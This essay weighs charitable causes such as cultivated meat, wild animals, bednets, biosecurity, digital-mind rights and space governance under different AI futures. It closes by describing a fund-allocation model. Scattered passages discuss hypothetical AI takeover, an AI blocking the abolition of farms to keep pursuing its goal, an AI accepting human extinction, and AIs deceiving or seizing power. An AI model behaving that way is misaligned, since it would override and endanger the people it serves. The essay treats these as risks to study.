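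AGI would help most with the science. Building factories would be harder, because the industry has almost no capacity today. McKay cites an estimate that growing 0.3% of the world's meat in bioreactors in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the drug industry's current bioreactor capacity. At the same productivity, growing all of it would take roughly 3,700 to 15,000 times that capacity. AI could greatly raise productivity, but the industry would still need to build the plants.

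Getting cultivated meat approved may take longer than building the plants to produce it. Most panellists at a 2026 conference chose fast approval over a 100,000-litre bioreactor or a huge fall in the cost of the liquid that feeds the cells. AI can prepare safety files and help officials read them, but officials may still insist on making the decision themselves. Seven American states, Italy and Hungary have banned cultivated meat, mostly under pressure from farm lobbies. Supporters and opponents could both use AI to persuade voters and shoppers.

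As an illustration, McKay gives AI a 95% chance of solving the science, factories an 85% chance of scaling up affordably, regulators a 50% chance of speeding up, political opposition a 40% chance of easing and consumers a 70% chance of accepting the product. If these are independent, the chance of all five is about 11%. One reader objected that governments can pass, repeal and reinstate bans until they settle on a stable policy, so politics shouldn't be treated as a single chance event. Leaving out the regulatory and political steps raises the result to 57%. The 11% is therefore a better estimate for a quick switch than for an eventual one, though a slow switch could still leave billions of animals on farms for decades.

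In Rethink Priorities' report *AI and cultivated meat*, Moulange and McAuliffe (2026) look at the nearer term and assume no AGI for five years. They expect AI to reduce some of the regulatory delay but probably not to overturn bans, and they consider its effect on public acceptance unclear.

Other researchers at Rethink Priorities had argued that even after AI found a cheap method, it would take years to build the factories. A reader asked how many years, and suggested that AI could go straight to an efficient process and that investors with a proven design could pay for many plants at once, perhaps building enough within a couple of years. The researchers conceded that this was a weak point in their argument. They now thought that social and legal barriers mattered most, partly because they could deter investors. But they wondered whether a flood of very cheap alternatives might change eating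 habits quickly. The exchange suggests that construction would cause a much shorter delay than the researchers first argued, but the length of any political delay remains as uncertain as before.

Advocates can work on some of these barriers now. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* gives the example of religious approval, without which as many as two billion Muslims might not accept cultivated meat. In May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority on Islamic law, approved cultivated meat, with conditions.

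### When price stops mattering

A second objection to the optimistic story is that AI would also make farmed meat cheaper. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* points out that robots, cheap equipment and a better understanding of biology would help farmers as well as their competitors. Cultivated beef might still be cheaper, because cattle turn much of their feed into things nobody eats. Shrimp waste far less, so cultivated shrimp might never compete on price.

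Price may not decide which meat people buy if they become very rich. In the essay's example, a millionaire can buy a year's supply of farmed meat for $10 or of cultivated meat for $10.25. The millionaire will eat whichever they like better, and only 13% of today's consumers say they would prefer cultivated meat. The essay gives an 80% chance that AI makes cultivated meat possible and, if it does, a 40% chance that most meat comes from cultivation or another method without living animals. Together these give a 32% chance that AI makes factory farms obsolete. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had put the second chance at 70%, which would make the combined chance 56%.

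Producers could switch to cultivated meat before shoppers do. It needs no slaughterhouses and cannot catch bird flu. One of McKay's readers, drawing on Bruce Friedrich's book *Meat*, expected the largest meat companies to support it because they have little money tied up in farms and could use patents to keep out competitors. The essay argued, in response to a similar point, that AI advanced enough to perfect cultivated meat could also control disease on ordinary farms.

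The 32% also depends on humans continuing to exist much as they are. In the comments, people who work on AI safety said that even if all goes well, they expect most minds to be non-biological and the remaining humans to be about as influential as the Amish are today. Some of them are 99% sure that farming will end. This difference in expectations may explain much of the gap between 32% and 99%. If there is a 90% chance that biological humans become marginal and farming then disappears, and a 32% chance that it disappears otherwise, the overall chance that farming ends is 93%. If the chance that humans become marginal is only 50%, the overall chance is 66%.

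If farms survive, they could treat animals much better or much worse. Good treatment costs money, but the cost would be tiny relative to the wealth of an AI-driven economy. Still, people already refuse many improvements that would cost them almost nothing. Sensors that detect illness early could also let farmers crowd animals more tightly without losing them to disease. McKay adds that if incomes rise before good meat substitutes are ready, people may eat more meat in the meantime, and the owners of the farms built to supply it would have a reason to defend them.

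### If a few people decide

A small group with the most powerful AI could ignore most of the obstacles on McKay's list. If it wanted to end animal farming, it could overrule regulators and repeal bans, which would raise the 11% to 57%. But McKay notes that where few people control AGI, cultivated meat has to compete with cancer, national security and profit for their attention. If there is a 20% chance that the group cares enough to act, the figure falls back to 11%.

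Public campaigns would have little influence on such a group, which may have only a dozen members, so advocates would need another way to reach it. One reader of *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* expected the future's values to reflect, very roughly, the wealth and power of people alive now. On that view, animals benefit if their supporters become rich or influential, though this is a slow and uncertain way to influence so few people.

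### Why wild animals may matter more

Vaintrob and West expect farmed animals to eventually lose their economic use, as oxen did after the tractor and messenger pigeons did after the telegraph. People would then keep animals mostly for sentimental reasons. Because people are much more sentimental about forests and wildlife than about broiler chickens, Vaintrob and West advise those planning for a transformed world to think mainly about wild animals.

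They allow that nostalgia or a powerful lobby could keep some farms open. American dockworkers won contracts that pay many of them to stay at home after machines took over their jobs, and farmers might win something similar. People might also find new uses for animals, such as producing a useful protein.

It is far from clear whether having more wild animals would be good for the animals themselves. Many die young from hunger, disease or predators, but nobody has measured how good or bad a typical wild animal's life is. Mal Graham, who wrote *Transformative AI and wild animals*, Wild Animal Initiative's first study of the subject, feels clueless about how good or bad these lives are and is wary of spreading poorly understood life to other planets. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at the same organisation, thinks wild animals' experiences are somewhat more likely than not to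 be bad on balance.

This uncertainty is a reason to wait before spreading animals anywhere. Suppose people could settle planets with a billion wild animals, whose lives are equally likely to be all worth +1 or all worth −1. Settling the planets now has an expected value of zero. If people first find out whether the lives are good, and settle the planets only if they are, the expected value is half a billion. Eckerström Liedholm adds that anyone who cares most about suffering has a stronger reason for caution, because the number of suffering animals cannot fall below zero, while AI could greatly increase it.

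Which animals deserve attention depends on more than their numbers. In *AGI & Animals*, a discussion hosted on the EA Forum (Tremlett, 2026), Aidan Kankyoku thought that settlers would be more likely to take factory farms than nature to other planets. Tristan Katz replied that they might want ecosystems to maintain a breathable atmosphere, and that people able to travel so far would surely have found a more efficient food than meat. Jim Buhler pointed out that even if most animals are wild, the comparison also depends on how much each animal can feel and how bad its life is. A donor with a ten-year horizon does not need to resolve this dispute, because proven methods can already help farmed animals.

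### If humans lose control

If misaligned superintelligence wiped out all life, as Dickens expects it would, there would be no animals left to help. That would be a loss for animals with good lives, but it would end the suffering of animals whose lives are worse than not existing. AI that let some people live might also let them keep farming animals, and AI with its own reasons for keeping animals might treat them better or worse than humans do.

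These possibilities complicate the claim that preventing a takeover helps animals. Buhler argues that work on AI safety deserves no credit for a future end to factory farming if a takeover would probably have ended it too. Another participant in Tremlett's discussion thought that AI that had escaped human control had at most a 0.1% chance of spreading wild animals to other planets, and that AI friendly to humans was at least ten times as likely to do so. This participant expected both kinds of AI to be good for animals in most scenarios, but thought the rare bad outcomes were large enough to outweigh the rest.

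In the formula for preventing a takeover, this would make the human future worth less than the AI future if only animal welfare counted. The participant did not treat the conclusion as a guide to action, which seems wise. It depends on guesses about tiny probabilities, and a donor who also cares about people has to count the billions who might die in a takeover.

### Training AI to weigh animals' interests

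Getting AI systems to care about animals might help whether humans or AI systems end up in control. Such systems could advise human rulers to treat animals well, and might treat animals well themselves if they took over. Advocates can build tests that score models on their concern for animals, or press developers to mention animals in the documents that describe how a model should behave. Eckerström Liedholm reports that a review of about 70 sets of ethical guidelines for AI found only two that mentioned animal welfare. Anthropic has since added a reference to it in the constitution that guides Claude.

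The first doubt is whether such training would last. Vaintrob and West think it could if developers carried the same documents over to more powerful models, or used today's models to produce training material for future ones. But developers might also adopt methods that don't involve constitutions, or remove anything that annoys customers, such as a refusal to explain how to cook veal. Vaintrob and West think a company's long-term commitment or a change in the law would last longer than a line in one model's instructions.

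Even lasting values might not determine what happens to animals. A farmer who cares about hens still has to compete with farmers who don't, and AI systems could face similar pressure. If consideration for animals made an AI slower or more expensive, people might use another one.

Concern for animals could also do harm. Alistair Stewart, a reader of the review, imagined an AI that aims to reduce the suffering of farmed animals and prevents people from abolishing farms, because without farms it could no longer pursue its goal. Dickens replied that a superintelligence that misread its instructions so badly would almost certainly wipe out humanity anyway. In West's example of the Mother Earth declaration, an AI could harm animals without misreading its instructions, by faithfully enforcing a rule that turned out to be bad for them.

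Eckerström Liedholm describes a more dangerous failure, in which a powerful AI adds up every creature's welfare. The total for tiny sea animals could exceed humanity's, so the AI might accept human extinction as a side effect of helping them. Eckerström Liedholm therefore opposes giving AI a strong commitment to total animal welfare, and also dislikes rigid rules such as a ban on helping to plan meals with meat. Flooding the internet with artificial training text seems unwise too, because companies would resent the manipulation. General guidance worked out with the developers looks safer.

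If there is a 20% chance that the training lasts, a 50% chance that AI values then decide how animals live, and a 60% chance that the result helps against a 40% chance that it does equal harm, the net chance of helping is 0.2 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 2%. Even 2% could be worth a lot if it affected all animals in a transformed world. But the net chance falls to zero if help and harm are equally likely, so most of the value depends on choosing the wording well. Vaintrob and West think such values would probably be good and recommend the work to people who are well placed to do it, but they would not move money to it from other promising projects.

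### A vote on whether animals would benefit

From 23 to 29 March 2026, EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) asked Forum readers to vote on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." Steven Rouk described the final vote as a slight majority against the statement. One group of voters mostly disagreed, another slightly agreed, and few or no voters mostly agreed.

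Tremlett, who ran the debate, let voters decide what "AGI" and "goes well" meant, so two people could expect the same future and vote differently. Buhler voted for zero agreement but did not expect AGI to be bad for animals, and thought nobody had good grounds for believing either answer. The vote shows that people who think about animals and AI disagree widely, but it is much weaker evidence about what will happen.

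Many of those who disagreed pointed out that industrialisation made people richer but also led to factory farming. Erich Grunewald accepted this but expected the pattern to reverse. He argued that farmed meat has little room left to become cheaper or tastier, while its substitutes have plenty, so new technology should eventually make it cheap for people to act on their existing concern for animals. Others hoped that people would want animals to be treated better once AI had helped them reason more clearly, which assumes that nobody locks in today's values first.

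The statement was also ambiguous in a way that matters to donors. Peter Wildeford noted that it could mean either that animals would do well in a world that had gone well for humans, or that the things that make AGI go well for humans would also cause animals to do well. The first could be true because rich, spacefaring societies have little use for farms. Only the second would give donors reason to expect ordinary AI safety work to benefit animals.

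Eckerström Liedholm put the chance that AGI would go well for animals if it went well for humans at about 30%, mainly because success would probably mean giving AI something close to present human values. Katz put it at 20%. Kankyoku and Dickens both put it near 70%, but neither concluded that work on AI could leave animals out. *Best of*, a selection from the week's 18 posts, summarises Kankyoku's argument that even a 10% chance of a bad outcome for animals is a reason to try to lower it. Optimists and pessimists could therefore support the same projects, whose value would depend on how much they improved the odds for animals.

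### What advocates should do now

Vaintrob and West do not think animal charities should change course radically. They recommend using AI tools in ordinary campaigns, raising money from people who have invested in AI, and researching possible lock-ins. They also favour skills and organisations that could adapt to many kinds of world. They advise against building a mass movement around AI and animals, and against funding narrow projects that would help only if AI transforms the world. They also give a low rating to campaigns to regulate AI-run farms, since new rules take years to win and might not matter for long.

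Others disagree about whether to build capacity. Hazo thinks short timelines make it less attractive, because trainees may have no time to use what they learn. Constance Li, whose organisation Sentient Futures works on AI and animals, thinks a network of capable people is a fairly good bet because it could act quickly once someone found a promising project. Li's argument is stronger for a small network, because a few people with contacts at AI companies could be useful within months, while a public movement would need years.

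To learn what could still influence a transformed world, Vaintrob and West ask whether AI systems that had taken over would keep animals, which decisions are likely to become permanent, and whether agriculture might change later than everything else. The answer to the last question could affect today's budgets most directly, because slow welfare reforms would be worth much more if farming stayed familiar for an extra decade.

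In a comment on McKay's analysis, Dickens tentatively argues that animal advocates should campaign for a pause in AI development, because they will probably lose their influence once AGI arrives and nobody can yet tell whether AGI would be good for animals. A pause would give them time to find out. They also have relevant campaigning experience, though Dickens is not very confident that a pause should be their first priority.

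A pause could harm animals by postponing the end of farming. Suppose AGI has a 70% chance of ending farming, and the outcome lasts 1,000 years whether or not farming ends. A one-year pause would then lose 0.7 farm-free years on average. To make up for that loss, the pause would have to raise the chance that farming ends by 0.07 percentage points, or by 3.5 points if the outcome lasts only 20 years. The case for a pause therefore depends on the outcome lasting a long time and on people using the extra year to improve it. It would be weak if AI companies and advocates merely did the same things a year later.

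*Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures* (Dickens, 2026) gives advice that depends on how soon superintelligence is expected and whether alignment is on track. If superintelligence is a long way off, there is time for moral philosophy, basic research and traditional campaigns. If it is near and alignment is on track, advocates should try to make sure that aligned AI cares about all sentient beings, partly by lobbying its developers. If it is near and alignment is failing, they should help to prevent disaster first, because their other work will achieve nothing if disaster happens. Dickens wants the movement to spread its effort over all three scenarios, while most individuals specialise.

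The scheme is useful, but its middle case leaves out who would give an aligned superintelligence its orders. The answer determines whether advocates should run public campaigns or lobby a few officials and executives. The last case is also too strict for work that helps animals before any takeover, such as installing stunners.

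## Global health, catastrophic risks, digital minds and space in each future

Bednets, like stunners in shrimp plants, start working almost as soon as they are installed. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) estimates that a $1 million grant in Uganda puts about 45,000 more children under five beneath a net. Campaigns usually distribute nets every three years, but each net protects well for only about two. Without nets, malaria and related causes kill about 0.64% of these children a year, and nets reduce that by 51%. The grant therefore prevents about 290 deaths (45,000 × 2 × 0.0064 × 0.51), or one for every $3,400. Further adjustments, mainly for nets that other funders would have paid for, raise the cost per death prevented to about $5,000.

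About 32% of the benefit comes later, as extra income that children who avoid malaria may earn as adults. If an upheaval wiped out all of that income, the nets would keep 68% of their value. Deworming would keep much less, because higher adult earnings are its main benefit. GiveWell relies mostly on a Kenyan trial that followed up children about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. For a child treated today, those points would fall around 2036, 2041 and 2046. Even without AI, it is unclear how long such gains last. Of ten studies that GiveWell consulted, three suggest that the gains shrink over time, two suggest that they grow, and five have mixed results.

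The rest of a saved child's life also depends on the AI transition, which could bring far better medicine under broad human control or an early death under AI rule. If a small group were in control, the child's access to that medicine would depend on the group's generosity.

### HIV programmes after the aid cuts

AI's clearest contribution to poor countries may be medical. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) points out that neglected tropical diseases cause about 12% of the world's disease but attract less than 1% of research spending. AI could make that research much cheaper, but drug companies would still prefer to develop drugs for patients who can pay, and someone would still have to deliver the drugs.

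HIV shows how politics can undo a technical success. The estimate of 14 million deaths that the researchers at Rethink Priorities cited is not for HIV alone, but for everything funded by USAID, the American aid agency, including food and schools. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025) compared a scenario where funding stayed at its 2023 level with one where it fell by 83% in 2025 and might then end altogether. It projected about 14 million more deaths by 2030 in the second scenario, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 19.7 million.

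The forecast assumes that a pattern seen across 133 countries will continue. Where USAID spent more per person, overall death rates were 15% lower and HIV death rates 65% lower. The researchers adjusted for income, health spending and sanitation, but other differences between the countries could explain part of the pattern. ISGlobal, the Barcelona institute where several of them work, says the outcome could also vary with how governments respond. Forecasts for aid from all donors also depend heavily on the size of the cuts. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* cites an estimate of 9.4 million deaths by 2030 if aid falls by 11% a year, while Collins (2026), in *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths*, reports a much higher figure for overall aid cuts.

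The United Nations programme UNAIDS warned in July 2025 of 4 million extra deaths from HIV alone by 2029, according to Daily Maverick's *UNAids HIV/Aids report calls for ‘global solidarity’* (2025). That would average 800,000 a year. Nothing on that scale has happened so far. UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) puts all AIDS-related deaths in 2025 at 570,000, the lowest level in more than 30 years. HIV programme funding fell by 18%, but total resources fell by only 6% because some governments spent more of their own money, according to The Financial Express' *World risks HIV resurgence as funding falls 18%*.

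The worst health effects may still be to come. UNAIDS (2026) found that countries protected treatment first, while prevention and testing suffered badly. People who catch HIV as a result will mostly fall ill years later. More inventions would not solve this problem. According to allAfrica's *'Science is Not the Problem'*, the head of UNAIDS thinks existing prevention tools could realistically end AIDS as a public health threat if they reached everyone who needs them.

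The cuts also show how much can depend on a few people. The US government suspended most foreign aid on 20 January 2025 and announced seven weeks later that it would cancel 83% of USAID's programmes. A small group with advanced AI could presumably act faster and would face less resistance. Helping poor countries pay for their own clinics gives them some protection, at least while they still have their own revenue and control their own budgets.

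### Would AI-driven growth reach the poorest?

Some health funders already take AI into account. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, raised its 2026 funding for programmes that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains the increase mainly by the large sums the foundation expects other donors to bring later. A secondary reason is that transformative AI, if it goes safely, could make the world so rich that people need less aid. Spending faster means accepting less health per dollar, and the foundation will now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, twice its previous limit.

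That secondary reason depends on poor countries sharing in the growth. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives some grounds for hope. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. However, these are not the poorest countries, and asking a chatbot for advice is very different from automating a factory. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports that World Bank economists expect the poorest countries to enter the AI era with heavy debts and little capacity to build the infrastructure they need. University of Auckland's *Economists urge action to prevent ‘AI poverty traps’* (2025) gives similar reasons to fear that AI could deepen poverty.

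Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) estimates what a delay would cost. Its model treats an economy as a collection of tasks:

Y = (K/f)ᶠ × (L/(1 − f))¹⁻ᶠ

Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is labour and f is the share of tasks that machines do. Growth speeds up as f rises. Firms automate a task once a machine costs less than a worker, which happens later where wages are low. In the essay's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but loses $48,000 in Lilongwe, where the worker costs $2,000. If machine costs halve every three years, a country whose ratio of machine costs to wages is ten times higher than another's automates about ten years later (3 × log₂10).

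In the main scenario, rich economies automate fully within 15 years and then grow by 18% a year, while developing countries follow ten years behind. After 25 years, average incomes in those countries are about a fifth of what they would have been without the lag. People there would still be richer than they are today.

The growth rate produces most of this gap, because ten years at 18% multiplies income about fivefold. The essay cites AI experts who expected growth of roughly 5% a year by 2050 in a rapid-progress scenario. At that rate, a ten-year lag would cost developing countries at most 39% of their income. The model also requires robots that can do nearly all physical work. If AI automated only desk jobs, poor countries with many young workers could specialise in the rest.

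The lag could also be worse than the model assumes. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, pointed out that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies. Countries that did catch up often began with low-wage factory work, which AI may automate. Rethink Priorities considers this one of the main dangers and wants development funders to pay more attention to trade and industrial policy.

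Under the foundation's method of comparing income with lives, cutting the lag by one year is worth as much as saving 115 million lives, and cutting it by one day is worth about 315,000. A $100 million programme that achieved a one-day cut would cost about $320 per equivalent life saved, far less than bednets. But nobody could detect a one-day change in a country's development, and the essay does not yet name policies that would cause one. The estimate is a good reason to fund research into such policies, but a weak reason to move money out of malaria programmes.

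Poverty also depends on who is in charge. Rethink Priorities argues that rulers have often improved schools and public services because they needed productive workers, a motive that automation would weaken. New demand for minerals could enrich rulers instead of the public, as in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which supplies most of the world's cobalt but remains very poor. Schooling might therefore be more useful under broad control, where educated people could help a country adopt AI, than under rulers who didn't need them.

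### Pandemics and nuclear war

AI may make work on pandemics more valuable. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster technological progress to reduce the skill and money needed to engineer a disease. They recommend stockpiling protective equipment, installing indoor far-UVC lamps (which emit a form of ultraviolet light that can disinfect air) and building systems to detect new pathogens.

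Suppose a stockpile of masks would stay useful for twenty years in a world like today's, with a 0.1% chance each year of the kind of pandemic it guards against. The chance that people will need it is about 2%. If AI raises the yearly risk to 0.5% but produces something better after five years, the chance is about 2.5%. The stockpile is then worth slightly more, even though it becomes obsolete four times as fast, and all of its benefit comes in the first five years.

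Masks work whether a terrorist, a government or an AI system released the disease. They also weaken blackmail by any group that threatens to release one. They would not protect people from an AI that had other weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Protective equipment is therefore most useful against an early or failed attempt to seize power. Mass surveillance could help to catch bioterrorists, but unlike protective equipment, it could also help a dictator find dissidents.

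AI could raise the risk of nuclear war by upsetting the balance between rivals. A country with effective missile defences could attack without fearing retaliation. Rivals who expected it to build such defences might strike first, while their own missiles could still get through. Very fast industrial growth could also multiply the number of warheads. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that today's arsenals would probably not cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but that arsenals many times larger could.

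Leaders might also have less time to think. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

The danger of war could be greatest just before one side became dominant, so limits on warheads and missile defences, and reliable ways to talk in a crisis, would help most if governments agreed to them before the balance of power began to shift. A treaty between rivals would have no purpose once a small group had no armed rivals, but it might have prevented a war before then. If AI systems took over, the treaty would probably not bind them, though the people it had kept alive would have lived some years longer.

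### Climate change

The benefits of cutting emissions come slowly, because carbon dioxide warms the planet for generations. A benefit due in 2060 keeps about 36% of its value at an obsolescence rate of 3% a year, but only about 3% at a rate of 10%. Projects that help people cope with the current climate can work much sooner. Rethink Priorities reports that weather forecasts sent by text message have raised crop yields in sub-Saharan Africa by up to 66%.

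New technology, such as cheap machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, could make climate change less severe. Cutting emissions today would then make less difference, because later generations could have removed the extra carbon anyway. AI also uses a lot of electricity, and making it more efficient may not reduce that use if people respond by using AI more.

If energy use grew enormously, waste heat could matter far more to the climate than carbon emissions. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth, their waste heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees. That much power is about 5,000 times what people produce now, or a little over 12 doublings. They think industrial output could eventually double every few years, or even every few months. Fusion emits no carbon dioxide, so a carbon tax would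 not prevent this warming, but a law limiting the planet's temperature might. Someone would have to be able to enforce that law, and today's climate campaigns could influence whether that happened only if human institutions still made the decision.

### Rights for digital minds

Work on digital minds may help nobody in a recognisable future, because we do not know whether AI systems feel anything, but billions of minds could depend on it in a transformed one. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that owners would design these minds for profit, much as breeders have selected chickens to grow as fast as possible.

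AI systems' statements will be poor evidence of what they feel. Customers want assistants and companions that seem human, so companies will probably make some that act as if they have feelings whether or not they do. Companies also have reason to train AI to deny being sentient, or to say it enjoys serving people, because this avoids awkward questions about its treatment.

MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them. They also propose that sentient minds be designed, at a minimum, to be able to state their interests accurately, refuse a task for a good reason and say that they want to leave. Since an operator can restore a digital mind from a saved copy, a real right to leave might also require a ban on reloading copies that had objected. Another possible rule would forbid simulating a living person without that person's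 consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse put research first because hardly anyone has studied which rights would make sense.

They expect early decisions to have lasting effects. The internet is still shaped by its first technical standards and by Section 230, an American law that limits websites' liability for what users post. Companies that build on a rule have a reason to defend it. Digital minds might be unable to challenge a bad rule if the law gave them no standing, and AI that enforced the law could keep such a rule in place far longer than any court has.

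The same persistence makes early mistakes more harmful. For example, if every copy of an AI had a vote, most political power would go to whichever AI copied itself fastest. Starting from one copy, an AI that doubled its number of copies every day could outnumber 100 million human voters in 27 days.

Giving AI systems rights could also make a takeover more or less likely. An AI that can earn money and pursue its aims openly has less reason to deceive people or seize power. But it also has more resources if it does attempt a takeover, and rules about its welfare might prevent developers from running some safety tests. Suppose rights reduce the chance that AI systems attempt a takeover from 20% to 15%, but raise the chance that an attempt succeeds from 20% to 30%. The overall risk of a takeover rises from 4% to 4.5%. If the chance of success rises only to 25%, the overall risk falls to 3.75%.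 Nobody knows these numbers well enough to tell which case is more realistic.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore do not recommend giving AI systems as many rights as possible. It seems sensible to begin with protections that would do little harm if the AI turns out to feel nothing, such as letting it end an abusive conversation. Votes and large property holdings can come later, because they give AI systems power that people may be unable to take back. If humans lost control anyway, their courts could no longer protect digital minds, whose treatment would depend on the AI systems in charge.

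### Claims to resources in space

Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so industry elsewhere in the Solar System could grow far larger than all industry on Earth. A country that got there first might dominate the others without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons. Its governments have changed completely since then, but the land still makes it powerful. Claims to other star systems could last even longer if, as they expect, settlers find them easier to defend than to attack.

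Their proposals range from a ban on owning resources in space to a requirement for United Nations approval. A rule could be temporary, or take effect only when an intelligence explosion began or the space economy reached 1% the size of Earth's. Missions beyond the Solar System would need broad international consent. Governments will probably decide much sooner who may mine asteroids, and that decision could set a precedent for far larger claims.

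MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other countries would be more likely to intervene against a grab for resources in space if it clearly broke international law. A treaty cannot physically stop a launch, so it would work only if countries intervened before one group became too strong to resist. If only careful countries obeyed the treaty, it might even help a reckless one get ahead.

Early rules could also divide space badly. For instance, an equal split among today's countries would leave nothing for digital people, who might later outnumber humans. Temporary rules reduce that risk. Rules that take effect only once the space economy reaches a set size would do little harm if it never grows that large, but governments would still need to negotiate them early. A space economy that started at 1% of the size of Earth's present economy and doubled every six months would match it in a little over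 three years. Governments may need longer than that to agree on a treaty.

### How each cause fares

The table compares the value of early work in each future with an estimate that ignores AI. "Up" means the work is worth more than that estimate, and "down" means it is worth less. Entries for the three transformed futures include benefits that arrive before the transition. Biosecurity is the only cause that looks more valuable in all four futures, although in the last column this depends on an AI attack that masks could help people survive.

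| Cause | Recognisable | Transformed, broad human control | Transformed, small group in control | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | Same: nets prevent deaths within about two years | Up: the children saved may get far better medicine | Unclear: survivors depend on the group's generosity | Down: some of the children saved may die young |
| Education, deworming and growth policy | Same: gains arrive over decades | Unclear: jobs may vanish, but skills could speed the adoption of AI | Down: rulers need fewer workers | Down: later income disappears |
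| Farm animal campaigns | Same: companies still respond to pressure | Down: farming may end or change completely | Down: public opinion counts for little | Down: human customers no longer matter |
| Biosecurity | Up: AI makes diseases easier to engineer | Up: danger may grow before better defences arrive | Up: protection weakens blackmail | Up: masks may save lives in early or failed attacks |
| Preventing nuclear war | Same: the danger resembles today's | Up: new weapons and defences upset the balance | Up: fear of one side's dominance could start a war | Unclear: the risk may rise first, but survivors have fewer safe years |
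| Cutting emissions | Same: benefits arrive over decades | Down: carbon removal may become cheap | Down: the group can repair the damage or ignore it | Down: AI-run industry determines the temperature |
| Rights for digital minds | Same: there may be nobody to protect | Up: early rules could cover billions of minds | Unclear: rights last only if the group respects them | Same: human courts protect nobody |
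| Space governance | Same: disputes stay small | Up: early rules could divide vast resources | Unclear: rules help only if rivals can still enforce them | Down: AI systems can ignore human claims |

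## How prioritisation models represent control and upheaval

Deciding how to divide $200 million among causes requires estimates of how much more or less valuable AI makes each one, and few people have tried to produce them. By Rethink Priorities' count, only 2% of the prioritisation work done in 2025 within effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) compared projects across causes. In May 2026 the organisation launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among eight specialist funds according to a mathematical model. Two of the eight work on global health, three on animals, and one each on biosecurity, nuclear weapons and AI.

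### From a fund's results to a share of the budget

Researchers first simulate what a fund would achieve with more money. They run the simulation thousands or millions of times and measure the results in the fund's own units, such as years of life saved or years of chicken suffering prevented. They then sort the results into six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead.

The model next scores each fund from the viewpoint of several worldviews. A worldview is a bundle of beliefs about matters such as how much a hen counts, how much to trust distant benefits and how to treat risk. The launch version had 14 worldviews, each with a credence, which is a weight that reflects how plausible the team finds it. For one kind of benefit, the score is

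score = w × Σ bₜdₜ

where w is the moral weight of that benefit, bₜ is the amount that arrives in period t, and dₜ is how much the worldview counts that period.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* applies this to GiveWell. Its estimates of life-years saved are 11,706 for the first five years, 910 for the next five, 325 for the following ten, 65 for the rest of the century and nothing after that. If the worldview weights these four periods at 100%, 95%, 85% and 70%, the score is about 12,900. Including the benefits of less disability and higher incomes raises the total to about 20,000.

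The model apparently counts all of a child's remaining years at the moment of rescue, which would explain why 90% of the life-years fall in the first five years even though the children saved have decades ahead of them. The estimates are per $1 million, according to Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*, and 13,000 life-years is what 200 children would gain if each lived another 65 years. Saving 200 children for $1 million matches GiveWell's cost of about $5,000 per death prevented. If the years are counted this way, the period weights cannot reflect whether AI later shortens or lengthens a child's life, so another input has to account for that.

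Worldviews favour different funds, so the model needs a rule for reaching a joint decision, called an aggregation method. Suppose a donor has 80% credence in a worldview that distrusts very optimistic outcomes and 20% in one that takes averages at face value. If each worldview controls its share of $10 million, GiveWell gets $8 million and the biosecurity fund gets $2 million. If the model instead averages the scores, weighted by credence, the biosecurity fund gets everything. Its face-value score is around 10³¹ because it includes all the generations who would never live if humanity died out, and a fifth of that is still far higher than GiveWell's score of 20,000. The launch version used nine aggregation methods and took a weighted average of the allocations they produced.

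The model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in increments of $2 million. After each increment, it lowers the scores of the funds that received money, because their best opportunities are already funded, until another fund becomes the better choice.

### One discount for everything except AI work

In the launch version, one fund worked to reduce the danger from AI, and the other seven had their scores cut because of AI. The announcement described the size of this cut as the chance of an AI catastrophe, so under a worldview with a 40% chance of catastrophe, the seven scores would fall by 40%. Marcus Davis, who heads Rethink Priorities, explained in the comments that the cut also covered AI making the work less effective, so a single number represented both human extinction and smaller changes such as the end of a restaurant's egg policy.

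Davis set that number at 40% after informally asking several people who work on AI or cause prioritisation, including some at AI companies. He called it an approximation not based on a rigorous model.

A uniform 40% cut is hard to reconcile with any single view of when upheaval will come. It corresponds to an obsolescence rate of about 24% a year for a project whose benefits arrive in years 1 to 3, but less than 2% a year for one whose benefits arrive in years 10 to 49. A donor who expected a steady 10% rate would cut the first project by 19% and the second by 91%.

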